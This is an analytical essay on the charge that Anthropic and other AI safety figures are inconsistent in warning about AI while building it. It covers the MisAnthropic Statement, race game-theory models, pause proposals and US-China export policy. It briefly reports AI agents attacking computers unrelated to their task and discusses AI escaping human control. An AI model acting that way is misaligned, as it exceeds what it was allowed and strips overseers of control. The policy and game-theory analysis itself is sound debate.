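# Warning About AI While Racing to Build It: How to Judge the Charge of Inconsistency Against AI Safety Figures

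## The accusation and the people it names

Some of the people who warn most loudly about advanced artificial intelligence also build it. The usual example is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 after disagreeing with OpenAI over its direction and its approach to safety. They have since presented Anthropic as the cautious one among the leading AI companies. Critics call that position a contradiction, hypocrisy, or a scheme to shape the law in the company's favour.

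On 18 November 2026, a large group of critics made the charge in three sentences in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They write that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first." They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" after it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation." They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that the public should reject its "reckless attempt to amass power."

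The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, led the effort. In a preamble, the organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and, they argue, uses that reputation to gain money and political influence. They timed the statement to Anthropic's first day of public trading, 19 November. The initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever. In the organisers' own account, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The statement criticises the company's posture and includes no test of its models. It also names no author and makes no specific request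 of investors, as Exame pointed out in *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026).

The signers are a strange mix. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, and George Hotz, the founder of comma.ai, are accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Joseph Jacks of OSS Capital come from open-source software. The academics include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the mathematician Peter Scholze and the moral philosopher R. Jay Wallace. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that the coalition disagrees about almost everything else.

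They can all sign because a charge of inconsistency doesn't require anyone to agree about the danger. A pause campaigner signs because she believes Anthropic's warnings, and an accelerationist can sign while thinking them overblown, though he must be less comfortable with the word "reckless". So the breadth of the list is some evidence that the tension is easy to see, but almost none about how dangerous AI is. The number of signatories is also an unreliable measure of agreement, in both directions. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought the text too strong, Exame reported, while Hendrycks said that some organisations agreed in private but feared that signing would harm their relationships or funding.

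### What the companies are racing to build

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. They have improved those models largely by scaling, or using more computing power, data and money. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, traced this history in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In 2012 researchers beat the competition at image recognition by training a system with more data and computing power than anyone had used before, and the same approach kept working for a decade. Clark put the frontier companies' spending on training infrastructure at tens of billions of dollars for 2025 and expected hundreds of billions for 2026. At that level of spending, a frontier developer needs investors and paying customers, whatever its motives.

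An AI race is a competition between companies or states in which each moves faster than it otherwise would because it fears falling behind. Each might prefer to go slower if the others did too. But a company that slows down alone falls behind, and slowing down may have no other effect.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Clark wrote in 2025 that AI had been useless for AI development a few years earlier, had then sped up programmers a little, and was now improving "bits of the next AI." Mint reported that Claude was responsible for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions by September 2026. The worry is that self-improvement could move faster than people can assess its risks, and could give a great deal of power to whoever achieves it first. Many in the field expect the process to end in superintelligence, AI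 that far surpasses human abilities.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale presents the same process as a selling point, a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps build the next. The physicist Max Tegmark, another signer, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of self-improvement in public and boast of it to investors in private. If he meant the filing, "private" is the wrong word, since anyone can read it. The company emphasized different things to the public and to investors, which may still be objectionable, but it didn't conceal either message.

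### The opposite attack

A year before the statement, Anthropic had faced nearly the reverse accusation. In his essay, which he first gave as a talk at a conference in Berkeley, Clark called himself an optimist about the technology who was also "deeply afraid," and he described today's AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." He urged the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, child safety and misbehaving systems.

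On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei issued a long public statement a week later.

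One line in Clark's essay fits Sacks's reading, though a frightened person could just as naturally have written it: "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things." Sacks's post offered no evidence to choose between the two readings. Within days he was making a different accusation, that "the real issue" was an agenda to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states. He also had interests of his own. 404 Media, in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, granted that many critics of the industry would share his suspicion of Clark's essay, but said it would be more persuasive coming from someone who was not shaping AI policy from inside the government.

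The two attacks are different charges that partly conflict. The MisAnthropic signers complain that Anthropic fails to act on its fear of AI, while Sacks holds that the fear is a tactic. If he is right and nobody at Anthropic is really afraid, then building AI contradicts none of their beliefs, and the fault is dishonesty. If the fear is real, building AI needs a defence, but "fear-mongering" is a poor name for the warnings. Both critics also complain about Anthropic's stance on regulation, but in opposite directions. CAIS accuses the company of resisting state bills such as California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, and so of wanting too little regulation, while Sacks thinks it wants too much. A company could do some of each by backing rules it already meets and resisting ones that would bind it, which is roughly what CAIS alleges, but each part of that claim would need its own evidence.

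### Whether the fear is real

Much depends on sincerity, and an earlier episode bears on it. In May 2023 CAIS, which now accuses Anthropic of recklessness, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." Mobile World Live reported that the signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

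Signing a statement requires little sacrifice. Altman had asked Congress to regulate the industry only two weeks earlier, according to InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*, and a suspicious reader can see both acts as parts of one plan. But the signers also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and many academics who had no AI company to promote. The industry did not invent this worry to serve its own interests. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, mocked such predictions. By October 2025 he was calling Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning of the danger while building the systems, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

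Others suspected the warnings were advertising. After Anthropic floated the idea of a worldwide slowdown within days of filing to go public, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the old complaint about "doom marketing," in which a company hypes its products by calling them terribly dangerous.

The second episode is better evidence. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a seven-post thread. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The thread had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt and that executives sounded more frightened in private than in the press. To explain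 why such people keep building, he wrote that many at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves."

His former colleagues largely backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees are more worried, and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Amodei himself said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The company's official reply was cooler. A spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic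 had always been open about the risks and had some of the industry's strongest safeguards (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no stake in promoting the company, though he still held shares in OpenAI. His word makes it hard to maintain that nobody at Anthropic is afraid, but it doesn't rule out that the company also profits from the fear. He is a weaker witness to Anthropic's conduct than the headlines suggested. He had worked there for four months, and he told Axios that he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to The Free Press Journal, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He objected to the race itself and where it was heading.

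### Five claims inside one charge

The accusation "They warn about it and they build it" combines at least five claims, and a critic can be right about any one of them and wrong about the rest.

1. The beliefs contradict each other. This is a matter for argument, and no leaked document will settle it. One has to state exactly what Anthropic's leaders believe about the danger, their rivals and their own influence, and see whether a person could hold all of it at once. Anthropic's answer is that slowing down could let the least cautious developers catch up. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, called this reasoning circular and suggested that under it nothing could ever make the company stop. That is a serious complaint, but a belief that no event could dislodge may still be consistent.

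2. The rules they ask for serve the people asking. Here the evidence is the text of the rules, who would pay to comply and which competitors would suffer. A benefit to the speaker gives a reason to look harder. It doesn't prove what moved him.

3. They say one thing in public and lobby for another in private. To show this a critic needs draft bills, letters and accounts of meetings, with dates, to lay beside the speeches.

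4. Their conduct does not match their warnings. Spending, product releases and promises kept or dropped all count, including Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 from a pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Selective lists are the hazard. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin drew up nine troubling acts by the company, Amodei answered with a list of costly good ones, an exchange that thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, went through item by item. Anyone can write either list.

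5. Somebody is applying the standard selectively. This one cuts in every direction. Selective advocacy means urging restraint where it costs others and growth where it benefits oneself or one's country, and critics suspect AI companies of it. But critics choose their targets too. Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, took up the question of why she attacks Anthropic when worse companies exist, and answered that Anthropic does a harm of its own by persuading people that superintelligence is safe in its hands. Dossier, in *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, accused the signers of seeking the very power over AI that they condemn in Anthropic. Only a comparison across companies and campaigners can test any of this.

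The dispute over a draft bill shows how little a finding on one charge of inconsistency tells us about the next. By September 2026 Anthropic had given a few congressional offices a draft federal law on AI safety, and a version leaked to the press. Critics objected that it would override state laws without replacing them with a strong enough federal standard. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language, and agreed that parts needed work. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted his defence at length and found it inadequate.

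If the critics are right that the draft was weaker than anything Anthropic had said in public, that would prove the company's lobbying didn't match its public statements. It would not prove that the draft favoured Anthropic over its rivals, because a weak law might suit all of them equally well. It also wouldn't show how carefully Anthropic tests its models, or whether OpenAI was asking the same offices for something even weaker. And a person could send Congress a bad bill while fearing AI and having coherent reasons to build it.

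## Testing for contradiction: can one fear AI and still build it?

Fearing a thing and building it isn't a contradiction in the strict sense, because one is a belief and the other is an act. People who are scared of flying get on planes. To make this charge stick, a critic has to show that no sensible set of further beliefs could take someone from "this may kill everyone" to "so we should build it." Anthropic's leaders offer such a set. Laid out in order, it has four premises:

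1. Somebody will build powerful AI anyway.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how.
3. A careful company at the frontier makes the total risk smaller than it would be without that company.
4. A rule that bound every developer would be better still.

Anyone who accepts the first three premises has a reason to build AI, and the fourth explains why the same people ask governments to restrain them. The premises are consistent, but they may still be false. The third is the easiest to doubt, because even if the first two are true, a new competitor could make things worse.

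Amodei gave his fullest recent defence of building AI despite its dangers in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he entered the field in 2014 hoping it would lead to better treatments for disease, and soon had to ask himself whether to work in it at all. People around him talked as if AI carried a fixed chance of disaster. He thought builders could change that chance through their choices about how carefully to train a model, what safeguards to put on it, how closely to study its inner workings, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong.

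Amodei then reaches the third premise through the "race to the top", his name for building carefully at the frontier so that market pressure pushes rivals to match. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and also compete with it for staff. When a recruit says that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

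He then admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." So the third premise has a built-in drawback that grows along with the benefit.

He also says he would stop if he came to believe that AI cannot be built safely. That partly answers Olson's complaint that nothing could make the company stop. But he sets no threshold, and the people who would have to change their minds are the ones running the company.

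### Slowing down only if others do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, states the fourth premise most clearly. The company posted it on 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American. Most of the essay is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

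From this they argue that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development, so that safety research and institutions can keep up. They expect Anthropic would do so too if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. They write that a pause by one company is possible immediately but "accomplishes much less," because it mainly changes who is in front. A useful pause would need several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. That is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that cheats could take the lead. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

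"We'll stop if you stop" is a coherent preference, but it is easy to announce while nobody can verify that anyone has stopped. Favaro and Clark promise that Anthropic will work on such verification, which is a better sign of sincerity than the conditional promise to stop.

Amodei's own statements on this point are harder to reconcile. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) recounts an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis thought so, and Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that." Yet in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Calling it infeasible is consistent with his position in January, when he said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Calling it undesirable fits less well. He gives three reasons: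 authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will do great good, and people can build it safely. The first would no longer apply if everyone stopped, but the other two would.

Read charitably, he wants everyone to slow down without stopping for long. That position is consistent, and the rest of the November essay supports this reading. But it is weaker than "we would all stop if we could," which a sympathetic listener at Davos probably heard.

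### When a careful company helps

The third premise is a claim about quantities, so it helps to write it as one. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that:

- *o* is the risk of catastrophe if another firm leads;
- *c* is the risk if the careful firm leads;
- *q* is the careful firm's chance of leading;
- *i* is the fall in rivals' risk that the careful firm brings about through its influence;
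- *a* is the risk it adds by speeding everyone up, which leaves less time to prepare.

If the careful firm stays out, the risk is *o*. If it enters, there is a chance *q* that the risk is *c* and a chance 1 − *q* that it is *o* − *i*, and the lost time adds *a* either way. So entry helps only if

*q*(*o* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*i* > *a*

If *o* is 20%, *c* is 12%, *q* is 0.3 and *i* is 2 percentage points, the first term is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points and the second is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, for a total of 3.8. Entry then lowers the total risk from 20% to 18.2% if the lost time adds 2 points, but raises it to 21.2% if the lost time adds 5.

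| Change to the example | Gain before counting lost time |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 points |
| The careful firm is barely safer than the rest (*c* = 18%) | 2.0 |
| It has no influence on rivals (*i* = 0) | 2.4 |
| Both of these | 0.6 |
| Its success makes rivals cut corners (*i* = −2) | 1.0 |
| It is twice as likely to lead (*q* = 0.6) | 5.6 |

The inequality doesn't include the overall level of danger. If *o* is 60% and *c* is 52%, the gain is still 3.8 points. So it isn't enough for a critic to point out that people at Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, because the argument depends on how much safer a careful builder is than a careless one. Many of the fiercest critics think that nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than its makers, so care barely lowers the risk and *c* is nearly as high as *o*. A person who thinks disaster is nearly certain or nearly impossible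 has no reason to enter. The argument suits someone who thinks the danger is serious but that effort can reduce it.

The evidence for influence is mostly anecdotal, and it is the input with the least data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on whether these work in the long term. Amodei's recruits show that rivals take an interest in a practice when they lose staff over it, but not that the rivals' models became less dangerous.

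The amount of preparation time lost is just as uncertain. If each lost month added one point of risk, a firm that brought dangerous systems forward by four months would cancel the whole gain in the example, while one that brought them forward by two would leave almost half of it. Defenders can say that one more competitor hardly matters in a field that already has several. Critics answer that every strong release pushes other firms to respond, and that the effects compound.

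The inputs also change together, which a table that varies them separately doesn't show. To put numbers on Amodei's admission, suppose the firm doubles its chance of leading by releasing stronger models sooner, and this increases the amount subtracted for lost time from 3 points to 5. The gain before that subtraction rises from 3.8 to 5.6, but the net benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The company's *c* may also change with its position in the race. In the laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and once both had chosen it, they were more likely to keep choosing it. A frontier developer may not behave like volunteers in a game, but a company that is careful in first place could become less careful in third.

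The inequality compares entry only with staying out and doing nothing. The founders could instead have spent those years campaigning for a ban or doing safety research elsewhere. If that would have reduced the risk by more than the net reduction from building, then building was the worse choice, even if every premise is true.

Deciding whether to found Anthropic in 2021 also involved different considerations from deciding whether to close it in 2026. Closing it would not recover the time already lost, so that loss is irrelevant to the second decision. But if a company worth $1.5 trillion shut itself down out of fear, that would alarm the public and politicians in a way that never founding it could not. Someone could therefore consistently think that starting Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be another, or that it was right to start and is now right to quit.

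### What the race models add

Rivals' behaviour has so far been an assumption, but game theorists try to derive it. The standard starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

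If a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth its safety level times *e*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals µ/(*en*), or 1 if that figure is above 1. Every team choosing this level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

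Putting µ = 2 and *e* = 1 into the three formulas in the paper gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, adding three teams raises the risk from zero to 60%. Knowledge also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. With five teams that lack this knowledge, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. However, extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

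This is a problem for the third premise. All the teams in the model want to avoid disaster, yet they still cut corners on safety. A well-meaning newcomer with the same incentives would be one more team cutting corners. To reduce the risk, it would have to differ in some way the model leaves out, for instance by refusing to trade safety for speed. But with five teams, complete safety would lower its score by a full point while its rivals give up only 0.4, and capabilities range only from 0 to 2, so it would often lose. The second premise makes the problem worse, because a team will take more risk to stop a rival from winning the more it fears that outcome.

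Later models change parts of this. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. Adding firms again increases both speed and danger. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

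A rational firm could therefore warn about AI and build it without being dishonest or foolish. It could also sincerely want rules for the whole industry, because they would relieve it of the pressure to cut corners. But this defence gives Anthropic no special credit, since the firms in the model have no special virtue. If Anthropic builds AI for the same reason they do, its position is coherent in the same way as every other competitor's, and the third premise isn't needed to make it so.

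One of their results does favour a careful firm. If a company can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well. This is a stronger mechanism for the *i* in the inequality than recruits' messages, but it depends on the commitment being hard to abandon. That is one reason Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause matters beyond the company's reputation.

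Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger does not make the racers stop. If a disaster would ruin the firm that waits just as surely as the firm that deploys, the harm is the same whichever a racer chooses, so only the prize affects the decision. This creates a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy at an expected loss, and the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that the race is already under way, so rivals will press ahead by default. He proposes two ways out, liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize, but both have to bind every racer.

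*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, reaches a more hopeful answer by asking what a player would do if the other side held back. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm from doom, and *p* the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds, both get 0. If only one side builds, its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is below 0 once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%, and Amodei has put the danger at 10% or more. But if the other side builds, building is still better than waiting, because waiting leaves the risk of doom in place and adds the risk of losing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who will each go after the stag only if sure that the other will too.

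So a person whose fear of AI stays the same should build it if a rival is building it and pause if the rival pauses. Anthropic took this position in June. The two models conflict less than they seem to, because Tan assumes the rival is already racing, while the stag hunt leaves open whether the rival will race.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when firms could stop each other without any law. In its model, two firms push a technology forward until each decides, irrevocably, to stop. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race has a limit, because past a certain level of danger a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. Information therefore makes it easier to stop, whereas in the 2013 result, information about a rival's strength led firms to gamble. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. If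 each firm thinks the other is probably the type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in ruin.

Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is very high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing, in which firms go only as fast as safety research allows, is. In between, both are possible. In one worked case from this middle range, a leader that slows down against a rival that never will earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. It loses about 1.5 percent and gains only a short period of safety. If the rival would slow down in response, the same first move leads to permanent safety. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms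 can hide their models, because a firm can build up a lead before anyone reacts. In the middle range, a long enough delay between building and releasing a model makes pacing unsustainable.

These models assume two identical firms that know how dangerous the technology is, but there are more than two real developers, and they disagree wildly about the danger. Competition also may not produce a rush. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes release too early to gain a first-mover advantage and sometimes wait to learn from a rival's mistakes. Still, taken together, the newer work makes the first premise look much less like a fixed fact.

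### "Someone else will"

Any developer racing to build AGI can say that someone else will build it anyway, but its rivals can point to that developer and say the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer who treats their speed as fixed overlooks part of the harm of racing. *What if we just didn't build AGI* objects that certain circles treat the arrival of AGI as an axiom and argue only about when it will come and what to do about it.

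The strength of the "someone else will build it" argument depends on how the danger compares with the profits in Fudenberg and Koh's scheme. If the danger is relatively low, each firm would race whatever it believed about the others, so the claim is true. In the middle zone, the claim is true because people believe it, so a builder who repeats it to employees, investors and governments is helping to bring about the race he regrets.

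A defender can accept all this and still ask what one company should do. A company's belief that its rivals will race can be correct even if they race because they all share that belief, just as a depositor in a bank run is right to think that the others are withdrawing. A single company can't move the group to a better equilibrium by changing its own mind. It can make its restraint easier to see and trust by opening its unreleased models to outsiders or making commitments that would hurt it to break. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access like an employee's, and in these models such a step helps more than another warning.

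### Wrong even if others would do it

Another objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the arithmetic is right. A factory may not dump poison into a river just because the factory upstream would have dumped something worse. Some acts are wrong even if others would do them, and building a machine with a real chance of killing everyone seems likely to be one of them.

Anthropic's defenders have a reply to the comparison with a factory that poisons a river. The factory adds to the poison already there, whereas the careful AI developer claims to reduce the total risk. If that claim is right, everyone is a little safer because the company exists, and so has a reason to want it to exist. A closer comparison might be a risky vaccine in an epidemic, which will kill some people but lowers everyone's chance of dying.

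But an outside body checks a vaccine maker's figures before approving the vaccine, and patients can refuse it. Nobody has checked *o*, *c* or *a*, and the people at risk from AI haven't agreed to the risk. So the reply defends building AI in principle, but a strong complaint remains about building it without permission. Amodei partly accepts this complaint, since he asks for a law that would require testing and audits.

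Even people who care only about consequences have a reason to keep firm rules against such acts, because we are bad judges of our own exceptions, especially when we profit from them. Suppose three firms each believe their own risk is 12% and everyone else's is 20%, so each can calculate that it is helping. They can't all be right. If each firm's risk is actually 16%, the first term of the inequality is zero, and if each also adds 2 percentage points through lost time, together they have made the world 6 points more dangerous, minus whatever good influence they had.

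Some people will hold that building such a machine is forbidden whatever the value of *q*. They may be right. If so, the charge against Amodei is wrongdoing, which is different from inconsistency and more serious. He has never said he accepts such a rule, so he can't be contradicting himself by breaking it.

### Saying it plainly

If Anthropic's leaders believe their own premises, critics ask, why don't they say outright that they want everyone stopped, themselves included?

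In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote of the risk that AI systems act on their own: "I believe the only solution is legislation." Lockwood quotes the passage in his notes on the essay. A month after *When AI builds itself*, staff at several frontier companies published an open letter asking for the tools to pace AI development. thezvi records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei, Clark and other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter and that the company endorsed it. In November Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

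The June essay asks for an option to pause and the letter asks for tools, but neither asks for a stop. It is fair to find that tepid from people who think the technology might kill everyone. But the four premises commit a person only to wanting whatever common rule lowers the risk most without sacrificing too much, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases may sincerely think that rule is a slower pace. Critics can reasonably demand that Anthropic put a number on the risk that would make it call for everyone to halt, and say who would measure it. Amodei has given the condition in words, but not in a form that an outsider could check.

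Defenders often compare the company to someone who favours a higher tax but doesn't pay it alone. She isn't a hypocrite, because she supports a law that would raise enough to pay for a hospital, while her payment alone would add very little to the budget. In the same way, a company can support a rule that slows everyone down without slowing down by itself.

The taxpayer comparison shows that wanting a rule doesn't oblige you to act as though it already existed. But a taxpayer who keeps her money barely changes the budget, while a frontier developer, by Amodei's own account, speeds up the field. A closer comparison is a fisherman who wants a quota on a shrinking stock and fishes hard until one is imposed. He too may be sincere, and he can say that other boats would take his share if he stayed in port. But he is also depleting the stock and getting rich from it, so his neighbours would be right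 to watch how he votes on the quota.

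## Testing the national version: caution at home, victory over China

Some of Anthropic's competitors are Chinese, so its defence also has a national version, in which the careful builder is a group of democracies rather than a company. On this view, the democracies should get well ahead of China in AI, stay there, and use part of their lead to proceed carefully. Critics see the same inconsistency on a larger scale, because Amodei wants restraint at home and victory abroad, and nobody wins a race by slowing down. But a side that is far enough ahead can slow down and still win. The position therefore isn't absurd, though it depends on the lead being real and on someone being willing to give up part of it.

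### How the lead became a safety policy

Amodei set out the idea in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do, and called it the "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of advanced chips, scale up quickly, and keep those chips and the machines that make them away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that even the holdouts would eventually do better by joining than by competing.

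The US already had the main tool, the sweeping export controls it imposed in October 2022 to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, chiefly to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, as one of the people behind them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching American models at lower cost, Amodei wrote that its success made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

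In 2024 Amodei valued the lead mainly as a way to protect democracy, but by January 2026 he also thought it could allow more caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if autocracies went without chips for a few years, democracies would gain a buffer they could use to build more carefully. But he saw a path only to "a slight moderation in AI development" and called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

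Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argued that the US might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the gaps in its controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. The company also wanted a lead for safety reasons. In a close race, it argued, firms on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent precautions, and governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind.

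Then in September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace" after all. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of the third step, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

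Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down between his January and September essays because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. The two essays can look contradictory, but comparing old and new quotations is a poor test of consistency when the facts have changed in between. His view of China, however, hardly changed.

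Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in *Situational Awareness*, a long and widely read essay published in June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive military advantage". He argued that every month of lead would matter for safety too, because two sides in a tight race would abandon caution, while a healthy lead would leave time to stop and get safety right. He also wanted the US to offer China a deal, but only once the US was clearly going to win.

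*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, is more pessimistic about the value of a lead. It too recommends that the US compete hard, for instance by making more of its own chips, and track advanced chips so that terrorists and rogue states can't get them. But it predicts that a state which saw a rival about to build superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If this is right, a growing lead is dangerous because it gives the side that is behind a reason to attack before it is too late.

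### Slowing them, speeding up, and agreeing

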